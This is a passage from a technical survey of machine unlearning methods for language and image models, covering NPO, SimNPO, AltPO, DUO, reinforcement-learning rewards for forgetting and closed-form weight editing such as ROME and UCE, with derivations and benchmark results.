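where $F$ is the forget set. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this one can never fall below zero. Differentiating it gives

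$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\frac{2\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The second factor is the gradient of gradient ascent, so NPO pushes in the same direction for each example and changes only the strength. At the start $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the weight is exactly 1. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and training has lowered the log-probability of an answer by 20. The ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is then $e^{-20}$, its power $\beta$ is $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, and the weight is $2 \times 0.135 / 1.135 \approx 0.24$. After a fall of 50 the weight is about 0.013. Smaller values of $\beta$ delay this fading:

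| Fall in the answer's log-probability | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 | Weight at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

As $\beta$ goes to zero, any positive ratio raised to the power $\beta$ goes to 1, so the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove this limit. They also prove that, for a simple logistic classifier whose forget examples hardly overlap, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

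The push to forget can also fade too early. In a 40-token answer, a fall of 20 in log-probability, spread evenly over the tokens, multiplies each token's probability by about 0.61. If the model had given each token a probability of 0.99, each would still have a probability of 0.60, and a model that always picks the most likely token would still reproduce the whole answer. By then, three quarters of the push has gone. This fits the argument by Yin and colleagues that, with losses of this kind, training on the retain set can outweigh what remains of the forget term.

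In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared NPO with gradient ascent on Llama 2 and TOFU, which has 20 questions and answers for each author. They scored forget quality by testing whether the unlearned model and a retrained one differ in how strongly they favour true answers over altered ones. They counted a p-value above 0.05, meaning that the test found no clear difference, as success. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only methods based on NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term passed while keeping most of the model's utility. On the 1% task, gradient ascent again peaked early, after six steps, while NPO levelled off without declining. The main comparison shows each method at its best epoch, which favours gradient ascent more than NPO. An engineer without a retrained model could not identify that epoch.

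The retain term improved forgetting as well as utility. Forget quality rose as the term's weight increased from 0 to 2, then fell between 2 and 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent but wrong replies, as a retrained model would. With a retain weight of 5, NPO passed the test even when the model had to forget half of the authors, and with a weight of 12 it passed when the model had to forget 90% of them.

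### SimNPO: removing the reference model

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the original model is a poor baseline. NPO requires every answer to become much less likely than it was under that model, including answers the model had barely memorized. The weight is also close to 1 for every example at the start of training, so NPO behaves like gradient ascent when gradient ascent can do the most damage. NPO penalizes long answers more in total because they have more tokens, although Fan and colleagues find them easier to unlearn. On the 5% task, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers and 0.58 for the shorter half.

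Their method, SimNPO, removes the reference model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length $|y|$:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The margin $\gamma$ is usually zero, and in that case the weight on the gradient becomes

$$\frac{2\,\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1 + \bar p^{\,\beta}} \cdot \frac{1}{|y|}, \qquad \bar p = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

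Here $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model currently assigns to the answer's tokens. The weight now depends on this mean. With $\beta = 1$, an answer with $\bar p = 0.9$ gets a weight of $0.95/|y|$, and one with $\bar p = 0.3$ gets $0.46/|y|$.

Fan and colleagues used the length-normalized reward from *SimPO* (2024), an alignment method that divides the reward by output length so that the model can't get a higher reward simply by writing more. Setting $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to zero in the NPO weight would not have worked, because the weight would then be constant and would no longer fade.

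Fan and colleagues also tested the argument on small artificial problems, using a GPT-2 model trained on random sequences of states. When one group of forget sequences had 20 steps and the other had 5, NPO had to damage the retained behaviour more than SimNPO did to forget the short group equally well. On the 5% TOFU task, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for NPO. Overall utility fell from 0.62 to 0.58 with SimNPO and 0.57 with NPO, but that average includes questions about real authors and world facts, on which performance hardly fell. On the retained fictitious authors, the material most similar to the target, the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones fell from 0.98 to 0.54 with SimNPO and 0.47 with NPO.

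On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, SimNPO kept a knowledge score of 48.27 on the retain set, about twice NPO's 23.71 but well below the original model's 67.01. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) finds that a model trained with SimNPO often drifts far from the original and loses much of its utility, even with a retain term, because nothing in the forget loss limits the distance. Both findings are consistent with SimNPO's formula, which drops the reference model. The reference model distributes effort badly across the forget set, but it also weakens the updates as the model moves away from the original. Without it, unlearning relies more heavily on the retain set.

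### AltPO: supplying plausible wrong answers

NPO does not specify what the model should say in place of the target. Mekala and colleagues found that models trained with NPO often answered questions about forgotten authors with nonsense or contradicted the question, for example by changing a name. These answers are worse than the fluent wrong ones that Zhang and colleagues describe. The standard TOFU scores do not capture the problem, because forget quality depends on the probabilities of prepared sentences and the utility score excludes the forgotten authors.

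Alternate preference optimization (AltPO) returns to the full DPO loss but uses plausible false answers as the preferred ones. The model itself generates them when prompted to change the facts in the true answer. For example, if the true answer says an author was born in one city, the alternatives name other cities. Mekala and colleagues generate five alternatives for each question, pair each with the true answer, and add ordinary training on the retain set.

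They introduced a score for how often GPT-4o mini judges answers about the forgotten authors to be sensible and consistent with the question. The results below are for Llama 2 forgetting 10% of TOFU.

| Method | Forget quality | Utility outside the forget set | Sensible answers about forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00004 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
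| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

Mekala and colleagues give NPO's last score as 0.52 in a second table, so it is uncertain how far NPO trails AltPO, but AltPO leads with either score.

When AltPO trained on the alternatives without penalizing the true answer, forget quality fell to about $10^{-12}$, even though the model wrote sensible answers. Teaching a model a new answer does little to suppress the old one unless the loss also penalizes it. Forget quality was 0.06 with one alternative, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. With only one, the model tends to learn the false answer as a new fact and repeat it confidently. Several alternatives spread its confidence, but it still makes false statements, which may be acceptable about a fictitious author but harmful about a real person. AltPO also needs the target information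 as questions and answers, so it would need further work to handle a novel or a folder of emails.

### Direct Unlearning Optimization for images

Most image methods in the previous section start from a word such as "nudity". Park and colleagues object that a prompt can suggest the same content in too many other ways. Their method, Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), trains on pictures instead. Penalizing a whole picture of a naked woman in a forest would also damage the model's ability to generate women and forests, so DUO pairs that picture with one that differs only in the clothing.

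Generating a second picture from a safer prompt usually changes the person and the background as well, so DUO uses an image-editing method called SDEdit:

1. The model generates an unsafe picture from the prompt "naked".
2. The program adds noise up to 75% of the way to pure noise, which removes detail but leaves the rough layout.
3. The model removes the noise again with "dressed" as the prompt and "naked" as the negative prompt.

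A nudity detector then checks both pictures, and the program generates new ones if the first contains no nudity or the second still does.

The DPO loss needs the probability of a finished picture, which a diffusion model cannot easily calculate because many different denoising paths lead to the same picture. The diffusion version of DPO substitutes the error in predicting noise. With $\epsilon$ as the noise added to a picture and $x_t$ as the noisy result, let

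$$\Delta(x_t) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t)\|^2$$

which is negative if the trained model predicts the noise better than the original did. For a safe picture $x^+$ and an unsafe picture $x^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta\,[\Delta(x_t^+) - \Delta(x_t^-)]\right)\right]$$

Training lowers the loss by making the model better at denoising safe pictures or worse at denoising unsafe ones. As with NPO, a very small $\beta$ turns the method into plain gradient steps, and Park and colleagues found that unrelated pictures then changed and lost quality.

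DUO adds an output-preserving term, $\lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T)\|^2$, because $\beta$ alone did not limit drift enough. Here $x_T$ is pure noise with no picture in it yet, so the term can preserve the model's original behaviour without protecting the unsafe features. Without this term, strong unlearning made ordinary pictures unrecognizable.

Park and colleagues trained a small added module on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and left the cross-attention layers alone. Nearly 90% of attempts to recover nudity failed, both with adversarial prompts and with an attack that uses the model's weights to learn a new token from unsafe pictures. Picture quality on ordinary captions stayed close to the original model's, but related content suffered more. At the setting they recommend against attackers who have the weights, pictures of women changed almost as much as they did under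 ESD (0.55 compared with 0.58 on a scale of perceptual difference), while pictures of men changed far less (0.20 compared with 0.58). All the training pictures came from the single word "naked". Park and colleagues do not report whether most of these pictures showed women, but if they did, the training pairs would have linked nudity partly to women.

Using more than 64 pairs made little difference, but all the pairs came from one prompt and showed much the same thing. A single module could not remove violence, so Park and colleagues trained separate modules on blood, suffering, guns and horror and merged them. The result still resisted fewer attacks than the nudity version. DUO learns what to remove only from the differences within its pairs, so it is likely to miss any kind of violence that none of the pairs shows.

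### Few-step image models

Many image generators now run in two to eight steps instead of fifty or more because they are distilled, meaning that developers trained a fast model to reproduce the results of a slow one. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that DUO and similar methods work poorly on these models. In an ordinary diffusion model, the error in the predicted noise is proportional to the error in the finished picture that the prediction implies. Some distilled models calculate the finished picture with a different formula, so the two errors are no longer proportional and the loss no longer measures how likely the model is to produce the picture.

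Their method, CePU, keeps the preference loss but replaces the noise error with a consistency error. It adds noise to a picture at two neighbouring levels, has the model predict the finished picture from each, and measures how much the two predictions differ. Training reduces this difference for preferred pictures and increases it for rejected ones, relative to the original model. Patel and colleagues derive the measure from the DPO reward by leaving out terms that link distant steps. They describe the result as a heuristic, so the support for it comes from experiments.

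Before unlearning, a detector recognized Angelina Jolie in 60.9% of one distilled model's pictures meant to show her. DUO and CePU both cut this to zero, but recognition of other celebrities fell from 68.0% to 26.2% with DUO and only to 55.1% with CePU. On a second model, she was still recognized in 18.8% of pictures with CePU and 28.1% with DUO. CePU also reduced nudity detections on the first model from 3,120 to 130. FADE, a fine-tuning method, reduced them to 57 but changed ordinary pictures about five times as much as CePU did.

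Objects do not fit the pair format because an object such as a French horn has no natural opposite to use as the preferred picture. Patel and colleagues solve this as NPO does, by dropping the preferred picture, and use a retain term to protect other objects. Across ten classes, recognition of the erased object fell from 64.1% to zero on average, while recognition of the others fell from 62.2% to 60.9%.

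### Reinforcement learning with a reward for forgetting

A preference pair covers two fixed outputs, whereas reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the acceptable ones, so the training data reflects the model's current outputs. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) introduces PURGE, a method that uses the GRPO algorithm to compare several answers to the same question. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it contains no term from a forbidden list and 0 otherwise. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

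Suppose the model gives four answers about Stephen King and only one avoids the listed terms. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the clean answer scores about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training makes the clean answer more likely and the others less likely, with a KL penalty to limit drift. If all four answers mention a listed term, every score is zero and the group doesn't train the model to forget.

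To build the list, GPT-4 extracts names and concepts from the model's answers about the target. The researchers then check them and keep the 50 most descriptive. Zaradoukas and colleagues tested PURGE on a 3.8-billion-parameter model using RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge of famous people. The scores measure how much of the correct information the model still gives.

| Model | Questions about the target (lower is better) | Adversarial prompts about the target (lower is better) | Questions about related knowledge (higher is better) |
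|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.523 | 0.601 | 0.538 |
| DPO | 0.516 | 0.600 | 0.542 |
| NPO | 0.257 | 0.369 | 0.457 |
| PURGE | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.525 |

DPO made the model forget almost nothing. NPO made it forget far more of the target knowledge than PURGE did, but also more of the related knowledge. Zaradoukas and colleagues attribute PURGE's weaker forgetting to its forget data, which was 22 times smaller than NPO's. That figure excludes the answers the model has to generate during training. PURGE is therefore a mild intervention for cases where keeping related knowledge matters more than complete forgetting.

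PURGE is limited by its list of terms, just as DUO is limited by its pairs. An answer that described King's life and plots without using any listed term would earn full reward. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that the reward misses such paraphrases.

For images, the reward can come from a classifier. Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, reward Stable Diffusion 1.5 for pictures in which a classifier does not find the target. A reward given only after the last denoising step gives little indication of which steps were responsible, so they train a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the unfinished picture at every step. In a comparison that rewarded attractive pictures and involved no unlearning, the critic made training faster and steadier than an earlier method that used only the final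 reward. The approach needs a reliable classifier for the target. *EraseFlow* (2025) points out that such classifiers do not exist for arbitrary visual concepts, and its own method works without a reward.

### Declining or forgetting

A common objection to this category is that the model learns to refuse instead of forgetting. *RULE* (2025) explicitly defines the goal of unlearning as a policy of refusing forbidden questions and answering the rest. It first trains the model to refuse questions in the forget set, then uses reinforcement learning to reward refusals on that set and informative answers to a boundary set of similar but permitted questions. *ASRU* (2026) applies the same idea to models that take both images and text. *Replay What Matters* (2026), which builds on RULE, describes RULE as learning to refuse rather than directly forgetting.

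The boundary set should reduce the excessive ignorance seen with "I don't know" pairs, because the model loses reward for refusing a harmless question that resembles a forbidden one. However, the boundary set does nothing to remove the forbidden information. A model needs to recognize a forbidden topic to refuse it reliably, so this training may even favour keeping some knowledge of the target.

Zhang and colleagues accept that refusals may be tolerable if the aim is only to prevent undesirable content, but not if the model should behave as though it had never seen the data. A model that never read about a TOFU author would usually invent an answer, so an observer can infer from a refusal about only that author that something was removed. Mekala and colleagues raise the same privacy concern about nonsensical answers. In their tests, the text quality of AltPO's answers about forgotten authors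 was statistically indistinguishable from that of a retrained model's answers, while NPO and the "I don't know" method both clearly failed on the 10% task.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for rewards, under which the model should, where possible, give a useful answer about the broader topic without revealing anything specific to the target. Asked about a novelist it has been trained to forget, the model might still discuss the novelist's genre. A reward for avoiding forbidden words does not distinguish this answer from a refusal or an evasive reply, so the engineer has to decide which of them the reward should favour.

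Even a perfect reward of this kind would measure only what the model writes. Zaradoukas and colleagues say it remains unclear whether PURGE erases knowledge from the model's internal representations or only makes it hard to retrieve. The same doubt applies to DPO, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, whose losses depend only on the probabilities of particular answers. There is somewhat better evidence that DUO changes the internal representations. When attackers used the weights to search for a token that would bring nudity back, the model often produced completely corrupted pictures, which suggests that training had damaged the visual features as well as their link to the prompt.

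## Locate-then-edit: finding the responsible weights and changing them

In most of the methods so far, a loss on the model's outputs determines which weights change. Locate-then-edit methods choose the weights first. How to find the weights and how to edit them are separate choices, so an engineer who has found the relevant neurons can switch them off, retrain them or calculate new weights for them.

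### Finding the relevant parts

A language model represents each token in its context as a vector, which is updated by each layer in turn. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Researchers often treat the MLPs as the place where a model looks up facts.

Causal tracing measures which of the vectors carry a given fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of":

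1. The model reads the sentence normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The program saves the vector for every token at every layer.
2. The program adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and runs the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. The program repeats the noisy run but puts back one of the saved vectors, or a few from neighbouring layers. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those vectors carried the information.

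For a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and a true answer $o$, the tracing effect of the vector $v_{t,\ell}$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ is

$$p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

Averaged over many facts, the effect in the MLPs is strongest in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

Gradients can narrow the search to single neurons. DEPN, a method for removing memorized personal details such as telephone numbers, scores MLP neurons with integrated gradients. An ordinary gradient shows how a tiny change in a neuron's activation would alter the probability of the private text. If the model is already almost certain of the text, this gradient can be close to zero even for an important neuron. Integrated gradients avoid the problem by adding up the effect while the activation $h$ rises from zero to its normal value $a$:

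$$\text{score} = a\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h}\right|_{h=ta} dt$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the private text $y$ after the prompt $x$. DEPN then sets the activations of the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

Causal tracing and DEPN measure only what a part of the model contributes to the target, but the same part may also support knowledge that the model should keep. WAGLE therefore scores each weight by its estimated importance to the forget loss, adjusted for its effect on the retain loss. It then trains only the weights with the best scores, using an ordinary unlearning loss such as gradient ascent or NPO.

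### Changing them

Switching off parts of the model is the simplest edit, but it also removes whatever else those parts do, as Mansi and colleagues found when they disabled the weights connected with Van Gogh. Restricting training to those parts is gentler because the retain term can still influence how they change.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a 2024 method for suppressing hazardous knowledge, combines restricted training with a loss on the model's internal activations. The engineer picks a layer, usually after trying several, and draws one random direction $u$ of length 1. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at that layer for a text $x$, and $h_{\theta_0}(x)$ is the original model's activation, training minimizes

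$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2$$

where $F$ is the forget set, $R$ is the retain set, $c$ sets the length of the random vector and $\alpha$ weights the retain term. Only the chosen layer and a few layers just before it change. Texts about the target, whatever they contain, now produce nearly the same meaningless activation, so the later layers have little to work with. As with NPO, the loss can't fall below zero.

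ROME and MEMIT calculate the new weights directly. Meng and colleagues designed them to correct facts, and chose the layers to edit from averaged causal tracing results. ROME treats the output matrix $W$ of one MLP as a memory that turns a key $k$, which represents the subject, into a value, which represents what the model knows about it. It first searches for a value $v^*$ that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix to

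$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

where $C$ is the average of $kk^T$ over ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$, and the factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the average change for ordinary keys as small as possible. MEMIT can edit many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. To use either method for unlearning, an engineer makes the new answer a refusal.

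### Unified Concept Editing

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) applies this kind of calculation to image models. It edits the cross-attention matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ and needs only the names of concepts, not images. It doesn't search for the weights to edit for each target, because Gandikota and colleagues chose these matrices in advance for every concept.

Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be one of the two matrices. $E$ holds the embeddings $c_i$ of the concepts to erase, and $P$ holds the embeddings $c_j$ of those to preserve. Each erased concept gets a target output $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}} c_*$, where $c_*$ is the embedding of a replacement, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for "nudity". The new matrix should send erased concepts to their replacements and leave preserved concepts where they were:

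$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero and collecting the terms that contain $W$ gives

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

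The program evaluates this formula once for each matrix, which takes seconds.

An example with two-dimensional embeddings shows what the formula does when concepts overlap. Suppose that the old matrix is the identity, which leaves every vector as it is. The concept to erase is $(1, 0)$ and should go to $(0, 0)$. The concepts to keep are $(0, 1)$, which has nothing in common with the target, and $(0.6, 0.8)$, which partly points the same way. The two factors in the formula are

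$$\begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 1.64\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 1.64\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.82 & -0.24\\ -0.24 & 0.68\end{pmatrix}$$

and their product is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.18 & 0.24\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The target shrinks to $(0.18, 0)$ instead of disappearing. The neighbour $(0.6, 0.8)$ becomes $(0.30, 0.80)$, losing half of what it shared with the target. Even the unrelated concept $(0, 1)$ moves to $(0.24, 1)$. Without $(0.6, 0.8)$ on the preservation list, the formula would erase the target completely and leave $(0, 1)$ untouched, but the neighbour would become $(0, 0.8)$. Overlap therefore weakens both erasure and preservation, and the preservation list determines how much it weakens each.

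UCE often erased objects more cleanly than ESD, the fine-tuning method. Gandikota and colleagues erased the same ten object classes one at a time, without a preservation list. After UCE, a classifier still recognized the erased class in 2.6% of pictures on average, compared with 12.6% after ESD. UCE did not reduce recognition of the other nine classes. It was less effective against nudity. Like ESD-x, UCE changes only cross-attention, and it reduced detections by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u.

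Gandikota and colleagues also erased increasing numbers of artists from the model while preserving the rest of a list of 1,000. With 100 artists erased, the score for how well pictures matched ordinary captions fell only from 31.32 to 30.08. With 500 erased, it fell to 21.06 and picture quality collapsed. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. The size of the text embeddings may also contribute. They have 768 dimensions in this version of Stable Diffusion, so in general no matrix can satisfy 1,000 separate constraints exactly.

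Several methods build on UCE. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* describes LOCOEDIT, which adds the search that UCE lacks by restricting the edit to the cross-attention layers most responsible for a concept. It also describes MACE, which trains a small added module for each concept and merges up to 100 of these modules with a closed-form calculation. The method in *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats UCE's calculation to produce a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

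### Protecting neighbouring concepts

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove a lower bound on the damage that UCE's least-squares formula does to an overlapping concept. If $N$ is the matrix that the formula inverts, $c$ the target and $p$ a preserved concept, then $p$ moves at least $\lambda$ times as far as $c$, where

$$\lambda = \frac{c^T N^{-1} p}{c^T N^{-1} c}$$

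In the two-dimensional example, $\lambda$ is $0.30/0.82 \approx 0.37$ for the neighbour. The target moved by 0.82 and the neighbour by 0.30, which is the minimum the bound allows.

Their own method makes preservation a strict condition by allowing only changes $\Delta W$ for which $\Delta W c_j = 0$ for every preserved concept $c_j$. Among these, it uses the change that comes closest to erasing the target. It also uses a better replacement, the combination of several safe concepts that lies closest to the target, so the matrix has to change less.

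The strict condition allows changes only in directions that no preserved concept uses. The two-dimensional example has no such directions because $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ span the plane, so no change would be permitted and the target would remain intact. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves room as long as the preservation list is short. For long lists, the method protects only the most important directions and allows small changes in the others.

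Zhang, Cheng and colleagues erased the ten object classes again, this time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and compared several methods. Their results for ConceptPrune, which removes the neurons associated with a concept, show that deletion can do a lot of damage.

| Method | Erased object still recognized (%) | Average loss on the other nine (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.9 | – |
| ESD | 7.2 | 19.5 |
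| ConceptPrune | 5.7 | 32.5 |
| UCE | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Double projection | 0.8 | 2.4 |

UCE did worse here than in its original tests. For example, golf balls remained recognizable in 56% of pictures, compared with 0.8% in the tests by Gandikota and colleagues. The two papers' figures are not directly comparable because the newer test used a different setup and merged similar classes, such as cassette players and tape players.

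Preservation still wasn't perfect, because the mathematics guarantees it only for the listed embeddings. In a real prompt, each word's vector also carries its position and information from the other words, so it differs from the listed embedding. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues therefore edited the embedding layers instead of cross-attention when they worked on FLUX, a newer image model. With double projection, recognition of the erased objects fell to 1.0% on average, and recognition of the other objects fell by 0.6 points. With UCE, the figures were 23.9% and 2.2 points.

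Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, question whether edits should add a correction to the matrix. In a small experiment, they halved every entry of the cross-attention matrices, and the model still drew a cat normally. Rotating all the columns of a matrix together by a small angle changed the cat into something else, while rotating each column independently ruined the picture. They conclude that the direction of a column carries the meaning, and that the model's general ability to draw depends on the angles between columns.

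An additive correction changes lengths, directions and angles all at once, whereas a shared rotation $P$ changes only the directions. In its basic form, their method looks for the rotation (or reflection) that best sends the targets to their replacements and leaves the other concepts in place. If the columns of $A$ are the current outputs for all these concepts and the columns of $B$ are the desired outputs, the problem is

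$$\min_{P^TP = I}\|PA - B\|^2$$

The singular value decomposition $BA^T = U\Sigma V^T$ gives the solution $P = UV^T$. The full method suppresses all the targets as one subspace, because separate replacements for many targets can conflict.

The difference from UCE grows with the number of targets. Sun and colleagues erased groups of celebrities and measured how often a face detector recognized the erased people and 100 others. With the original model, the detector recognized the others 97.5% of the time.

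| Celebrities erased | UCE: erased people recognized (%) | UCE: others recognized (%) | Rotation: erased people recognized (%) | Rotation: others recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 90.9 | 0.6 | 96.9 |
| 50 | 38.9 | 88.3 | 2.7 | 95.9 |
| 100 | 58.7 | 76.8 | 3.4 | 94.4 |

A rotation loses no information, since the reverse rotation restores the old matrix exactly. The method therefore redirects the names very effectively but doesn't delete what the model learned about the faces. Sun and colleagues also note that its pictures can fall between concepts instead of matching the chosen replacement, and that relations and combinations of concepts need further work.

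### Knowledge editing as unlearning

Researchers developed ROME and MEMIT to update facts, and papers on language-model unlearning seldom compared against them. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five editing methods, each used to replace the original answer with a refusal, against four baselines: gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and DPO. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change located MLP weights. AlphaEdit is a version of MEMIT that restricts the change to directions unused by preserved knowledge, much as double projection does for images. GRACE and WISE store edits in a separate memory, so any success with them is not evidence that locating and rewriting knowledge works. The baselines were weaker than the best available because they did not include NPO.

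Li and colleagues tested two kinds of knowledge. For pretrained knowledge, the models had to forget 40 real-world facts, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. For fine-tuned knowledge, they taught the models 400 questions and answers about invented contracts, then made them forget 20. The Llama 2 scores below measure how much the model's answers overlap with the true ones. A good method scores low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

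| Method | Pretrained: forget | Pretrained: retain | Fine-tuned: forget | Fine-tuned: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Ascent with KL penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
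| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

AlphaEdit gave the best balance on pretrained knowledge and, unlike gradient difference, did not use a retain set. It was also the most robust when GPT-4 rephrased the questions. Its forget score rose from 0.08 to 0.14, while DPO's rose from 0.36 to 0.52.

WISE and AlphaEdit did not perform well on fine-tuned knowledge, although Li and colleagues describe them as performing well in every setting. AlphaEdit preserved little of the other contract knowledge, scoring 0.25 on Llama 2 and 0.12 on Mistral. With WISE, Llama 2 hardly forgot the contracts, and Mistral scored only 0.13 on the real-world facts it was meant to retain. Li and colleagues suggest that models may store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently. The contract questions also closely resemble one another, so an edit aimed at some of them may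 affect the rest.

ROME and MEMIT destroyed the model in both tests because dozens of edits added up to an excessive change in the weights. Unlearning can avoid this in a way that ordinary fact correction can't, because many questions can share one refusal. Li and colleagues joined several questions into one prompt and made a single edit for each group. They scored the results by adding the retain score to one minus the forget score, so 2 is ideal and a destroyed model gets 1. With 80 facts in groups of five, ROME reached 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, compared with 1.64 for AlphaEdit, 1.60 for gradient difference and 1.12 for DPO.

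A low forget score doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit replied "204 years ago". Li and colleagues improved such replies by having the model write a suitable refusal for each question before the edit. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain, 2025) tested ROME, WISE and a third editing method on TOFU's fictitious authors and found that editing could beat existing unlearning methods in some settings. However, the editing methods still could not cover everything the model should forget without damaging its overall performance.

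### Does locating the knowledge help?

ROME works well for single edits, and its designers used causal tracing to choose where to edit, which seems to support locating a fact before editing it. Hase and colleagues tested the connection between tracing and editing on individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, had learned, and used causal tracing to locate each one. They then used ROME at different layers to insert a false answer and measured how much that answer's probability rose.

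The strength of the tracing effect in a layer was a poor predictor of how well edits worked there, which suggests that locating a fact does not help in editing it. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME overwrote facts with an average success above 96% in every layer tested except the last.

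Hase and colleagues then tried other editing methods and versions of the task closer to unlearning, including one that lowered the probability of the true answer. Across all combinations, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Causal tracing may correctly show where a fact passes through the model but still be a poor guide to where to edit.

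These tests measured the model's answers straight after the edit. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, but they attribute this to its search for components that affect the output, which tends to find those that turn a known fact into an answer. If an edit breaks only those components, the fact stays in the model and a different question may still retrieve it. Guo, Syed and colleagues propose editing the earlier MLP layers that look up the fact and add it to the subject's vector.

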